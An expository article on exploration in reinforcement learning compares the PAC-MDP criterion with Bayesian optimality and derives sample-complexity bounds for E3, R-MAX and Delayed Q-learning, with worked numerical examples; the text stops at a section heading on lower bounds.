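# PAC-MDP guarantees and Bayesian optimality as criteria for exploration in reinforcement learning

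## What does each criterion ask of a learning agent?

A reinforcement learning agent learns to act from the rewards its actions bring, without being shown the right action. After each action, it receives a number that measures how good the immediate outcome was, and it must act again in a new situation. Because it observes only the results of the actions it takes, it faces a trade-off at every step. It can exploit, by taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far, or explore, by taking another action to learn from the outcome. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, explain that an agent that explores too little may never converge on the best behaviour, while one that explores too much starts to earn good rewards only late.

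Researchers have proposed two standards for how well an agent handles this trade-off. The PAC-MDP criterion (short for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") limits how often an agent may act badly, and the limit must hold in every environment of a certain kind. Bayesian optimality requires an agent to earn the highest possible average reward across the environments it might be in, with each environment weighted by how probable the agent considered it at the start. An agent that is exactly Bayes-optimal can still fail the PAC-MDP criterion.

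### Environments, policies and values

Both criteria use the same model of the environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009), a finite MDP has S states, A actions, a table of transition probabilities, a table of rewards and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a random reward with mean R(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that the distributions of the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent always sees which state it is in and knows S, A and γ, but it does not know the two tables.

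A policy is any rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, a stationary policy, chooses based only on the current state. A learning algorithm is a more complicated policy, because its choice in a given state also depends on what it has seen so far. We can therefore define the value of the learner itself, including the effects of its future learning, and both criteria use this value.

The value of a policy π from a state s is the reward it can expect to collect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

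V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). This number is also the effective horizon, roughly how many future steps matter to the agent. With γ = 0.99 it is 100. Later rewards still count, but those after step T can add at most γ^T/(1−γ) to a value. Kearns and Singh calculate how large T must be to bring that remainder below a tolerance ε, which for rewards of at most 1 is (1/(1−γ)) · ln(1/(ε(1−γ))). With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1, which is one percent of the largest possible value, T is about 460 steps. Some papers, such as *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009), drop the discount and add up the rewards over a fixed horizon of H steps. The definitions then carry over with H replacing 1/(1−γ).

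The optimal policy π∗ has the highest value from every state, and V∗(s) denotes that value. An agent that knew the tables T and R could compute π∗ by standard planning methods before acting, so it would have nothing to explore. Exploration is a problem only because the agent has to learn T and R through the same actions that determine its reward.

Exploration is not very hard in the smallest case, a multi-armed bandit. This is an MDP with one state, like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and an agent can try each machine in turn. Jamieson, in slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, states that about 1/ε² tries of each machine are enough to find one within ε of the best. He then uses a "combination lock" to show why the same method fails in an MDP. The states form a chain of H stages. At each stage, one of A actions leads to the next stage,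 and the others lead to a dead state that the agent cannot leave. Suppose the only reward is at the end of the chain. An agent that picks actions at random reaches it with probability 1/A^H, which is about one in a million with two actions and twenty stages. To do better, the agent has to remember which stages it has solved, return to the furthest stage it has reached, and try new actions there. Exploration in an MDP therefore takes planning, and the agent may have to take many steps without reward before it reaches an action worth trying.

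### Counting poor steps

Before Kearns and Singh's work, the known results for general MDPs were asymptotic. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, converges to the right estimates if the agent visits every state infinitely often. This result leaves open how much reward the agent gives up along the way and how it should arrange its visits. A finite-time guarantee needs a definition of success, and researchers needed several attempts to find one that an agent could meet.

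No learner can guarantee a discounted return close to V∗ when the return is counted from the first step, though this is the obvious criterion. Kearns and Singh observe that when all steps weigh the same, an agent can later make up for its "youthful mistakes", meaning the low rewards of its early learning, but under discounting it cannot. If γ = 0.99 and an agent earns nothing for its first 500 steps, all later steps together carry 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, of the total weight, so its return stays close to zero even if it acts optimally from then on. In Kearns and Singh's discounted guarantee, the algorithm therefore runs for a polynomial number of steps, halts in some state, and with high probability outputs a policy that is within ε of optimal from that state onward.

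*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) reviews the other options. One could average the discounted return over all the states the agent visits, but this is equivalent to maximising average reward, whatever the discount factor. One could also give the agent a reset button that returns it to a fixed start state, as Claude-Nicolas Fiechter did in 1994 in the first polynomial guarantee of this kind. A reset helps when the agent's first action can take it permanently into either a region rich in reward or a poor one. The agent has no information when it chooses, so it seems unfair to penalise it forever for choosing wrongly. Most real learning problems have no reset button, but judging the agent from its current state also handles this case, because an agent in the poor region is compared with the best policy available there.

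Kakade (2003), in his thesis *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, kept the idea of judging from the current state and dropped the halt. His definition scores the learning algorithm itself at every step of one unbroken run. Let L be the algorithm and hₜ its history up to step t, which ends in state sₜ. Write V^L(hₜ) for the discounted reward that L can expect to collect in the true MDP from step t on, given that history. Step t is a poor step if

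V^L(hₜ) < V∗(sₜ) − ε

and the sample complexity of exploration is the total number of poor steps in the run, however long the run lasts. Strehl and colleagues build the PAC-MDP definition on this count. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if there is a polynomial p such that, for every finite MDP, every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1,

Pr[ number of poor steps ≤ p(S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1−γ)) ] ≥ 1 − δ

If the memory and the computation per step also stay within a polynomial, they call the algorithm efficient.

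"Every finite MDP" means that the guarantee must hold even if someone who has read the algorithm's code picks the environment. The same polynomial must apply to all of these MDPs. A polynomial bound rules out trying every policy in turn, because an MDP with S states and A actions has A^S stationary deterministic policies. With twenty states and two actions, that is already more than a million, and the number grows faster than any polynomial in S.

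The tolerances ε and δ cover two ways an agent can fall short. No algorithm can be sure which policy is optimal from finite experience, so the criterion accepts a policy whose value is within ε of optimal. The failure probability δ allows for runs in which unlucky outcomes mislead the agent. For example, a machine that pays out half the time will fail ten times in a row in about one run in a thousand, and an agent that sees this will draw the wrong conclusion. The algorithm receives both numbers as inputs, so the definition describes a family of agents, and smaller tolerances require longer exploration.

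The definition allows the poor steps to occur at any time. An agent may behave well for a million steps, act badly for a few hundred and then recover. Strehl and Littman argue that no definition for general MDPs could avoid this, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some region of the state space and will have to make mistakes there while it learns. The bound limits the total number of poor steps. Kakade stresses that it does not grow with the length of the run, so the poor steps become a negligible fraction of a long enough run.

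An exploratory action does not automatically make a step poor, although Kakade loosely labels the near-optimal steps "exploitation" and the rest "exploration". V^L(hₜ) accounts for everything the algorithm will do after step t. If an agent tries a doubtful action once, loses less than ε in expected value by doing so, and then returns to good behaviour, its value stays within the tolerance and the step is not counted as poor. An agent that keeps repeating a mediocre action makes a poor step each time, even though it explores nothing.

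The count also depends on expected reward, which can differ from the reward an agent actually receives. Strehl and Littman therefore define the average loss as V∗(sₜ) minus the discounted reward the agent collects from step t onward, averaged over the steps of a trial. They prove that any PAC-MDP algorithm also brings this loss below ε, with high probability, over trials of polynomial length.

### Where the name comes from

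A few years after Kakade's definition, *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, Li, Wiewiora and colleagues, 2006) introduced the term "PAC-MDP" for algorithms that satisfy it with a polynomial bound. "PAC", short for "probably approximately correct", comes from the theory of supervised learning. Leslie Valiant proposed the PAC model in 1984, and Dana Angluin's 1988 work gave it that name. In this model, a learner receives labelled examples from a fixed but unknown source and must output a rule for labelling new ones. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1−δ and "approximately" to the error ε.

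A reinforcement learner departs from that model because its own decisions determine what data it sees. The guarantees also differ, since Valiant's learner makes all its mistakes during training and then commits to an answer, while a PAC-MDP agent may make mistakes at any time. The agent also need not detect when it has learned enough; Strehl and Littman require only that it execute a near-optimal policy most of the time. The criterion resembles the mistake-bound model that Nick Littlestone proposed in 1988, in which a learner makes predictions in sequence and may get only a polynomial number of them wrong over the whole run. Strehl and colleagues draw this parallel but note that Littlestone counts wrong predictions, whereas a PAC-MDP mistake is a policy of low value.

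In recent papers, "PAC" has drifted back towards Valiant's meaning. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, calls an algorithm (ε, δ)-PAC if, after a specified number of episodes, it outputs a policy that is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1−δ. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term in the same way and treats it as a direct extension of the supervised case. As Jamieson tells his students, this guarantee covers only the final policy, and the agent may perform arbitrarily badly during training. That suits an agent that trains in a simulator, but it offers no protection when training happens on real patients or real roads, where Kakade's count is more relevant. Ma and Lee (2025) still use the older sense in *EUBRL*. They prove a bound on the number of poor steps over an infinite run, though they evaluate the agent's policy at each step as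 if learning stopped there.

### Maximising return under a prior

Kakade starts his discussion of exploration from another goal. Suppose the agent knows the probability distribution from which its MDP was drawn. Then there is a well-defined best strategy, the one with the highest expected total reward, where the expectation is over both the draw of the MDP and the randomness within the run. Kakade remarks that the trade-off between exploration and exploitation is "artificial" from this point of view. An agent following the best strategy chooses every action to maximize expected total reward. It may try an unfamiliar action because the information should increase later reward by more than the agent gives up now.

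This is Bayesian optimality. The designer gives the agent a prior b₀, a probability distribution over MDPs that expresses what the agent believes before its first step. Following Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, one scores a policy L by its expected return averaged over that distribution:

J(L) = ∫ V_M^L(s₁) db₀(M)

Here V_M^L(s₁) is the value of L from the first state if the true MDP is M. When the prior covers only a few candidate MDPs, the integral is a weighted sum. A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes J over all history-dependent policies, including learning algorithms. The formula contains no tolerance or failure probability.

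As the agent acts, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each MDP by the probability that this MDP would have produced the observed history. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) explains that the objective accounts for both the agent's present uncertainty and how each future observation will change it. The paper also points out that a Bayes-optimal policy can always be found with enough computation. Averaging over a prior makes this possible, though the problem remains very hard. When M is unknown, no amount of computation can find a policy that maximises V_M itself, because a policy that is best in one MDP is usually bad in another and the agent cannot compute which one it is in.

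Dimitrakakis notes that a Bayes-optimal policy is the best choice on the assumption that the true MDP was drawn from the prior, and that it need not be the optimal policy for the true MDP.

### The two criteria side by side

A small numerical example illustrates both definitions. An agent faces two slot machines. The left one pays 0.5 every time. The right one pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent does not know which. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 10 if the right machine pays 1, and 5 if it pays 0, since the best policy is then to play left forever.

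Suppose an agent tries the right-hand machine once and stays with it only if it pays. In the good world it earns the full 10. In the bad world it gets nothing on the first step and plays the left-hand machine afterwards, for a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. With ε = 0.4, the PAC-MDP criterion counts no poor steps in the good world and one in the bad world, where the agent's value at the first step is 0.5 below the optimum. If each world has a prior probability of one half, the agent's average return is 7.25. No other strategy does better, so the agent is also Bayes-optimal.

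Another agent plays the left machine 100 times before it tries the right one. It takes at most 100 poor steps in either world, and the PAC-MDP criterion allows a fixed number like that. But its average return under the prior is barely above 5, because by the time it finds the better machine, the rewards are discounted to almost nothing.

| | PAC-MDP | Bayesian optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Where must the agent do well? | In every finite MDP, with probability at least 1−δ | On average over the prior |
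| What must it match? | The optimal policy for the true MDP, to within ε | The best policy that starts from the same prior |
| What counts? | The number of poor steps, whenever they fall | Discounted reward from the first step |
| What must the designer supply? | The tolerances ε and δ | A prior over MDPs |

The top row shows the difference between a worst case and an average. If the prior gives some MDP a probability of one in a thousand, then failing completely in that MDP lowers a Bayesian agent's expected value by at most a thousandth of the maximum value. An algorithm that fails in even one such MDP is not PAC-MDP.

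The second and third rows are connected. The PAC-MDP criterion compares the agent with a policy that already knows the environment. No learner can match that policy from the start, so the criterion has to allow a number of suboptimal steps and judge the rest from whatever state the agent has reached. The Bayesian criterion compares the agent with other learners that start from the same prior. They all make mistakes while learning, so the criterion can count reward from the first step without demanding the impossible. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, note that the Bayes-optimal policy cannot expect to earn more than a policy with full knowledge of the MDP, and that the two are equal in, for example, the degenerate case where the prior contains only the true MDP. With the slot machines, an informed player would average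 7.5. A Bayes-optimal agent averages 0.25 less because it lacks that knowledge, and the Bayesian criterion does not count the difference against it.

As for the last row, a prior can be false because it is a claim about the world, whereas ε and δ only set what the designer will tolerate. A prior is also a much larger object. For an MDP with ten states and four actions, it is a distribution over all possible combinations of 400 transition probabilities. In return, the designer can use it to encode knowledge about the problem. The early PAC-MDP papers assumed no prior, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. Strehl and colleagues let their algorithms start from an upper bound on the value of each action, but such bounds can express only a little of what a designer may know about, for example, which transitions resemble one another.

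Even with a sensible prior, the Bayesian criterion is hard to use because of the computation it requires. Strehl and colleagues call optimal exploration under a known prior an extremely difficult task, tractable only in special cases. The best known of these is the bandit problem, which John Gittins solved with a formula that scores each machine separately. Strehl and colleagues present near-optimal behaviour on all but a polynomial number of steps as a "relaxed but still challenging and useful goal". This goal is easier computationally, since some PAC-MDP algorithms run in polynomial time. But "relaxed" misleadingly suggests that any Bayes-optimal agent would also meet it. Kolter and Ng proved in the same year that Bayes-optimal behaviour can fail the PAC-MDP test.

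## How do E3 and R-MAX limit the number of poor steps?

An agent that mostly follows its current estimates and occasionally takes a random action does not satisfy the PAC-MDP criterion. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* proves that in some MDPs such an agent has at least an even chance of needing about A^S exploratory actions before it finds a near-optimal policy. The proof uses a version of the combination lock in which every wrong action sends the agent back to the first state.

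Kearns and Singh's Explicit Explore or Exploit (E3) was the first algorithm to avoid this problem in general MDPs with a polynomial guarantee. At certain points it computes one plan for exploring and another for exploiting, then chooses between them. R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) achieves the same effect with a single plan. Both guarantees hold because an agent that is not earning near-optimal reward must have a fair chance of soon learning something new, and there is only a limited amount to learn in a finite MDP.

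### E3: known states and a partial model

E3 records the rewards it receives in each state and the states that follow each action. While it is in a state it does not know well, it performs what Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering, which means that it takes the action it has tried least often there and breaks ties at random. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action in it at least m_known times, where

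m_known = O( (N·T·G_max/ε)⁴ · Var_max · log(1/δ) )

N is the number of states, written S in the PAC-MDP definition. T is the horizon time, the number of steps after which the remaining discounted reward is too small to matter. G_max is the largest total reward the agent could collect in T steps, and Var_max is the largest variance of the reward in any state. The tolerances ε and δ have their usual meaning, and O(·) hides a constant factor. The threshold is large but polynomial.

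The agent builds a model of part of its environment from the set of known states, K. The known-state MDP, M_K, consists of these states and one extra state, s₀, which stands for all the states that are not yet known. Transitions between known states are the same as in the real environment, but every transition that leaves K leads to s₀. This state is absorbing, meaning that the agent cannot leave it, and it gives no reward. Because rewards are never negative, a policy's return in M_K is a lower bound on its return in the real environment.

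The agent has only an estimate of M_K, based on observed frequencies. Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma shows how accurate this estimate must be. If every transition probability and mean reward in the estimated model is within α = O((ε/(N·T·G_max))²) of its true value, then every policy's value in that model is within ε of its value in M_K. The lemma has to cover every policy because nobody knows in advance which one the planning step will select.

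The proof separates rare transitions, whose probability is at most β, from common ones. In T steps the agent crosses a rare transition with probability at most βNT, so even a badly wrong estimate of what follows has little effect on the value. For a common transition, an absolute error of α is a relative error of at most α/β. Over T steps these relative errors compound and change the probability of a whole path by a factor of at most (1 + α/β)^T. Kearns and Singh set β = √α, which keeps both effects small and produces the square in the required accuracy. An average over m samples typically has an error of about 1/√m, so an error below α takes about 1/α² samples. This second squaring, combined with the first, gives the fourth power in m_known.

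### The explore-or-exploit lemma

Kearns and Singh prove that from any known state, at least one policy in M_K earns within ε/2 of the real environment's optimal T-step value or reaches s₀ within T steps with probability at least ε/(2G_max).

The proof divides the paths that the optimal policy for the real environment might follow for T steps into those that stay within the known states and those that leave them. A path that stays has the same probability and reward in M_K as in reality, so the paths that stay contribute no more than the policy's value in M_K. If that value is more than ε/2 below the optimum, the paths that leave must contribute at least ε/2. No path has a return above G_max, so the paths that leave must have a total probability of at least ε/(2G_max), which makes the optimal policy itself a good way to explore.

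E3 finds the right policy by running two planning computations on its estimated model, without acting in the environment. Each uses value iteration, which finds the best action in every state with one step left, then with two steps left, and so on up to T, in about N²T operations. The first computation uses the estimated rewards and returns the best exploitation policy. The second instead gives s₀ the maximum reward and every known state zero reward, so it returns the policy most likely to escape from the known states.

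Kearns and Singh first describe the algorithm assuming that the agent knows the optimal value. The agent checks whether its exploitation policy comes close enough to that value and, if not, follows the exploration policy for T steps. They then remove this assumption by having the agent check the exploration policy first. The agent computes the probability that this policy reaches s₀. If the probability is at least ε/(2G_max), the agent explores. Otherwise, the lemma guarantees that the exploitation policy is near-optimal. The drawback is that the agent explores every state it can reach in reasonable time before it exploits, even if it already has an excellent policy. For practical use, Kearns and Singh suggest exploring with a probability that falls over time, for example as 1/t.

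### Why exploration ends

E3 performs balanced wandering only in states that are not yet known, so each state accounts for a limited number of wandering steps. By the pigeonhole principle, some state must become known after at most N(m_known − 1) + 1 wandering steps, and all states must be known after about N·m_known. These steps need not be consecutive. Kearns and Singh treat the number of actions as a constant here.

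An attempt to explore can fail, but each attempt has a probability of at least ε/(2G_max) of producing another wandering step. Apart from a logarithmic factor, about (G_max/ε)·N·m_known attempts are therefore enough to make every state known. Since each attempt takes up to T steps, the total is

O( (N·T·G_max/ε) · log(N/δ) · m_known )

Once every state is known, E3 has no unknown states left to explore, so the lemma implies that it can only exploit. E3 may find a near-optimal policy well before that. In the discounted case, the failure probability δ covers the chance that the estimates for some known state are wrong despite many samples, and the chance that repeated attempts to explore fail. Kearns and Singh limit both with Chernoff bounds, which are standard inequalities for how far an average of many random outcomes is likely to be from its expectation.

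On the lock that resets after a wrong action, E3 learns the first state before the others because it keeps returning there. Its exploration policy then leads through the first state to the second, where it wanders until that state is known too. Suppose that the lock has twenty stages with two actions each, that the agent needs m tries per action, and that T is long enough to cover the chain. Each try at stage i takes i steps, because the agent needs i − 1 steps to get back to that stage. The total is 2m·(1 + 2 + … + 20), or 420m steps. This total grows with the square of the number of stages, whereas the number of steps random exploration needs doubles with every stage added.

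### R-MAX: one plan for both purposes

E3 gives the unknown a value of zero when it plans to exploit and the highest possible value when it plans to explore. R-MAX combines these computations. It uses the estimated rewards for everything it knows and the maximal reward for everything it does not, and then it simply follows the best policy in this partly fictitious model. In the discounted version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, the algorithm keeps track of state-action pairs instead of whole states:

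1. Set Q(s, a), the estimated value of taking action a in state s, to 1/(1−γ) for every pair.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest Q.
3. For the first m tries of each pair, record the reward and the next state.
4. When a pair reaches m tries, mark it as known. Recompute Q for all known pairs from the equation Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′), where the sum is over next states s′, the maximum is over actions a′, and R̂ and T̂ are the observed averages. Leave all other pairs at 1/(1−γ).

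The agent always takes the action that looks best, with no separate exploration step. The two slot machines show how this leads to exploration. With γ = 0.9, both machines start with a value of 10. Suppose the agent tries the left one first and learns that it pays 0.5. The left machine's value drops to 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, because the agent could switch afterwards to the right machine, which it still values at 10. It therefore plays the right machine until that machine is known too. If the right machine pays nothing, the values become 5 for the left and 4.5 for the right, and the agent plays left from then on.

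The corresponding lemma needs only one policy. Kakade proves a version of it for values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let M⁺ be the optimistic model with correct estimates for the known part, let π be the optimal policy in M⁺, and let P be the probability that π reaches something unknown within the horizon. Then

V^π in M ≥ V^π in M⁺ − P ≥ V^π∗ in M⁺ − P ≥ V^π∗ in M − P

The first inequality holds because π collects the same reward in both models unless it reaches something unknown, in which case it loses at most 1. The second holds because π is the best policy in M⁺, and the third because M⁺ never gives less reward than the true environment M. Therefore, if R-MAX is doing worse than the optimum by more than ε, P must be greater than ε. R-MAX does not need to determine whether it is exploring or exploiting, and it does not do so.

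Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted this property because their paper covers zero-sum stochastic games, in which an agent and an adversary choose actions at the same time, and both choices determine the reward and the next state. An MDP is the special case in which the adversary has only one action. When the adversary has more than one, E3's explicit choice fails, because the agent may decide to explore while the adversary keeps it away from everything unknown. R-MAX avoids this problem because its model is correct in the known states. If the adversary keeps the agent there, the agent earns about as much as the model predicted, and that prediction was at least as high as the optimal value.

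The original guarantee also concerns average reward instead of discounted reward. Brafman and Tennenholtz compare R-MAX with the best policy among those whose average reward settles close to its long-run level within T steps. They prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, R-MAX comes within 2ε of that policy's average reward in a polynomial number of steps. This result gave a formal justification for optimism in the face of uncertainty, which many earlier algorithms had used. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that a leading survey of the field listed it under "Ad-Hoc Techniques".

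They also simplified the simulation lemma. Their proof changes the true model into the estimated model one time step at a time, without separating rare from common transitions. If each of N transition probabilities is off by at most ε/(N·T·R_max), where R_max is the largest reward, then changing one time step shifts the distribution over paths by at most ε/(T·R_max). After T changes, the shift is at most ε/R_max, and the effect on average reward is at most ε. The required accuracy is proportional to ε, whereas Kearns and Singh needed ε².

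Kakade then turned the result into a bound on the number of poor steps. He dropped the assumptions about how quickly policies settle, and reduced the number of samples by requiring the estimated next-state distribution to be accurate as a whole rather than in each entry. Up to logarithmic factors, and with the other quantities fixed, his bound grows as S²A, the number of transition probabilities in the MDP.

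### Three conditions for a PAC-MDP guarantee

Strehl and colleagues generalised Kakade's proof into a theorem that covers any algorithm that stores an estimate Qₜ(s, a) for each state-action pair and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Vₜ(s) is the highest estimate in state s, and πₜ is the policy of always choosing by the current estimates. The theorem also requires a set Kₜ of known pairs at each step, which may depend only on the history so far. It uses a model, M_Kₜ, that behaves like the true MDP on known pairs. If the agent takes an unknown pair in this model, it receives the value Qₜ(s, a) and nothing more happens.

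With probability at least 1−δ, three conditions must hold at every step and in every state:

1. Optimism: Vₜ(s) ≥ V∗(s) − ε. The estimates are never much too low.
2. Accuracy: Vₜ(s) − V^πₜ(s) ≤ ε, with the policy's value taken in M_Kₜ. The estimates are correct for the known part.
3. Bounded learning: the number of changes to the estimates plus the number of visits to unknown pairs never exceeds some number ζ.

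Under these conditions, with probability at least 1−2δ, the algorithm is within 4ε of optimal on all but

O( ζ · V_max/(ε(1−γ)) · ln(1/δ) · ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) )

steps. Here V_max is an upper bound on the estimates and on the true values, and without special knowledge it is 1/(1−γ). The 4ε instead of ε changes only the constant, because one can run the algorithm with a tolerance of ε/4.

The proof looks H steps ahead, where H = (1/(1−γ)) · ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) is long enough that later rewards add at most ε. Let P be the probability that the agent changes an estimate or reaches an unknown pair during those H steps. Write V^L(hₜ) for the true value of the learning algorithm at step t, as in Kakade's definition. Then

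V^L(hₜ) ≥ V^πₜ(sₜ, H) − 2V_max·P

≥ V^πₜ(sₜ) − ε − 2V_max·P

≥ Vₜ(sₜ) − 2ε − 2V_max·P

≥ V∗(sₜ) − 3ε − 2V_max·P

where the values of πₜ are again in M_Kₜ. In the first line, the algorithm behaves exactly as πₜ would in the model unless it changes an estimate or meets something unknown, and either event can cost at most 2V_max. The second line adds the rewards after step H. The third uses accuracy and the fourth uses optimism.

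If P is below ε/(2V_max), the last term is less than ε, and the agent is within 4ε of the optimum. Otherwise the agent has a probability of at least ε/(2V_max) of learning something in the next H steps, and by the third condition it can do so at most ζ times. A coin that lands heads with probability p needs about ζ/p tosses to produce ζ heads. Each run of H steps is like one toss, so the agent can spend about ζ·H·V_max/ε steps in this second case before it has nothing left to learn.

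Without optimism, this argument fails. If an agent underestimates a good action, it may never take that action and collect the data that would correct the error. It could then act badly forever without changing an estimate or visiting an unknown state-action pair. The agent corrects an overestimate, however, because it takes the action and finds that it is worse than expected.

R-MAX satisfies all three conditions if m is large enough. Optimism holds because the algorithm gives unknown pairs the highest possible value. Accuracy follows from a simulation lemma, provided that the estimated next-state distribution of every known pair is within about ε(1−γ)/V_max of the truth, adding up the errors over all next states. For a distribution over S states, the total error after m samples is about √(S/m). With V_max = 1/(1−γ), the number of tries per pair must then be of order

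m ≈ S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴)

Each of the SA pairs can be unknown for at most m visits, so ζ is about SA·m, or S²A/(ε²(1−γ)⁴). The theorem multiplies this by V_max/(ε(1−γ)), which equals 1/(ε(1−γ)²), and the result is the R-MAX bound:

S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶), up to constants and logarithms.

The derivation uses inequalities for averages that assume independent samples, but the agent's earlier results influence whether it ever tries a state-action pair again. Strehl and colleagues point out that the inequalities still hold, because each new outcome depends only on the current state and action.

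MBIE-EB is another algorithm of this kind. It replaces R-MAX's switch from unknown to known with an exploration bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience.

### Learning without a model

R-MAX and E3 both store a table of transition probabilities, which has S²A entries in the worst case. Kakade asked whether an agent must learn such a table accurately to act well. Strehl and Li answered no with Delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that stores only a few numbers for each state-action pair. They call it model-free because it uses less memory than a full description of the MDP would take.

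Delayed Q-learning starts every estimate at 1/(1−γ) and always takes the action with the highest one, as R-MAX does. But it tries a state-action pair m times before attempting to change that pair's estimate. It then averages the m observed values of r + γV(s′), the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and adds a small constant ε₁ to keep the estimate optimistic. It accepts the new estimate only if it is lower than the old one by at least ε₁. If an attempt fails and no other estimate has changed in the meantime, it stops trying to update that pair until another estimate changes.

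These rules make the three conditions easy to satisfy. Each estimate starts at 1/(1−γ), cannot fall below zero, and falls by at least ε₁ whenever it changes, so it can change at most 1/(ε₁(1−γ)) times. The set Kₜ contains the state-action pairs whose estimates are nearly consistent with the estimates for the states that follow them. The agent cannot compute this set without the true transition probabilities, but the theorem only requires the set to exist. Strehl and Li show that the agent can visit a pair outside Kₜ at most 2m times before that pair's estimate falls.

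The resulting bound is of order SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸). It has one fewer factor of S than the R-MAX bound because each update needs an accurate average of a single number, while R-MAX needs an accurate distribution over S next states. However, the algorithm discards its samples after each attempt and may have to collect new ones thousands of times, so the bound grows faster in 1/ε and in the effective horizon. Delayed Q-learning needs much less computation than R-MAX. With a suitable data structure, each step takes time at most proportional to ln A, while R-MAX has to solve its whole model again whenever it learns something new.

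### What the bound amounts to in a small problem

Consider an MDP with five states, two actions, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1. The effective horizon is 20, and so is the largest possible value, which makes ε half a percent of the maximum. Without constants and logarithms, the R-MAX bound is

25 × 2 × 10³ × 20⁶ = 3.2 × 10¹² steps.

At one step per second, an agent would need about 100,000 years to take that many steps. With δ = 0.05, restoring the logarithms multiplies the number of steps by about 33, to around 10¹⁴.

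| Algorithm | Order of the bound | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| E3 | S⁵/(ε⁵(1−γ)¹⁰) | 3.2 × 10²¹ |
| R-MAX | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 3.2 × 10¹² |
| Delayed Q-learning | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |

The E3 row follows from Kearns and Singh's bound if T and G_max both equal the effective horizon, rewards are at most 1, and the number of actions is treated as a constant. At this ε and γ, the bound for Delayed Q-learning is lower than the bound for R-MAX only when the MDP has more than 4,000 states.

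The R-MAX figure is the product of three numbers: 8 × 10⁷ tries for each pair, 10 pairs, and 4,000 steps for each try.

The 80 million tries come from the simulation lemma. To keep the value of every policy accurate to within 0.1, the proof requires a total error of about 1/4,000 in each next-state distribution. It assumes that on each of about 20 steps, an error of that size might send the agent to a state worth 20 less than the one it expected, which gives 20 × 20 × 1/4,000 = 0.1. In most environments the next states differ less in value and errors in different places partly cancel, but the proof must also cover environments where neither is true. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the agent needs 4,000² samples, times five because there are five possible next states. Strehl and colleagues note that the factor S in m would disappear if each action could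 lead to only a few states.

The proof also assumes that all ten pairs must become known, but an agent may need far fewer. If the designer can supply an upper bound on each pair's value that is lower than 1/(1−γ), R-MAX can start from those bounds. Strehl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it will then never try a pair whose bound is clearly below the optimal value of its state, so only the remaining pairs count towards the total.

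The 4,000 steps per try come from the coin-tossing part of the general theorem. That part covers cases where the agent acts badly and has only a slim chance of reaching anything unknown, about 1 in 200 over each stretch of 20 steps, ignoring constants. Such environments exist, but in a five-state MDP the agent can often reach an unknown pair within a few steps, which makes this factor closer to 5 than to 4,000.

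A worst-case bound multiplies these pessimistic assumptions together, even if no single MDP satisfies them all. It is an upper limit on the number of poor steps, not an estimate. Kearns and Singh say they made no serious attempt to minimise their bounds, and they expected practical versions of E3 to do considerably better. Strehl and colleagues also warn that such bounds can be too conservative for MDPs that arise in practice.

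But the algorithm itself causes some of the excess, because m is one of its inputs. With the two slot machines, where γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.4, the R-MAX bound is about 31 million steps, and the formula for m gives 62,500 tries per machine. If the right-hand machine pays nothing, an agent with that m will still play it 62,500 times, and every one of those steps is poor. The agent that tried the machine once and then went back to the left one made a single poor step. R-MAX can't stop after one try because its guarantee must also cover machines that pay at random, and it has no way to use the knowledge that these two machines don't. A designer can choose a much smaller m, but then the proof no longer applies.

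Brafman and Tennenholtz noted that the sample size is the only one of their bounds that matters for implementing R-MAX. They said they had little intuition about how well the algorithm would perform in practice, and they doubted that a bound polynomial in the number of states would be useful for realistic problems. A problem described by thirty yes-or-no variables has about a billion states. Rao and Whiteson later reported that R-MAX performs poorly in practice, which they attributed to its random early exploration. Until the agent has learned a state's parameters with confidence, its observations there don't affect which action it tries next. They proposed another PAC-MDP algorithm, V-MAX, to address this.

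A better analysis can remove the rest of the excess, which comes from the proofs. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) went furthest, with upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

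## How few poor steps can be guaranteed, and what does counting them leave out?

Better proofs can lower an upper bound only as far as the number of poor steps that every algorithm must take in some MDP. Strehl and colleagues proved that this number is at least of order

(SA/ε²) · ln(S/δ)

In the earlier example with five states, two actions, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, SA/ε² is 1,000, while the R-MAX bound is 3.2 × 10¹². Later work has nearly closed this gap by raising the lower bound and reducing the upper one.

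### A lower bound from bandits

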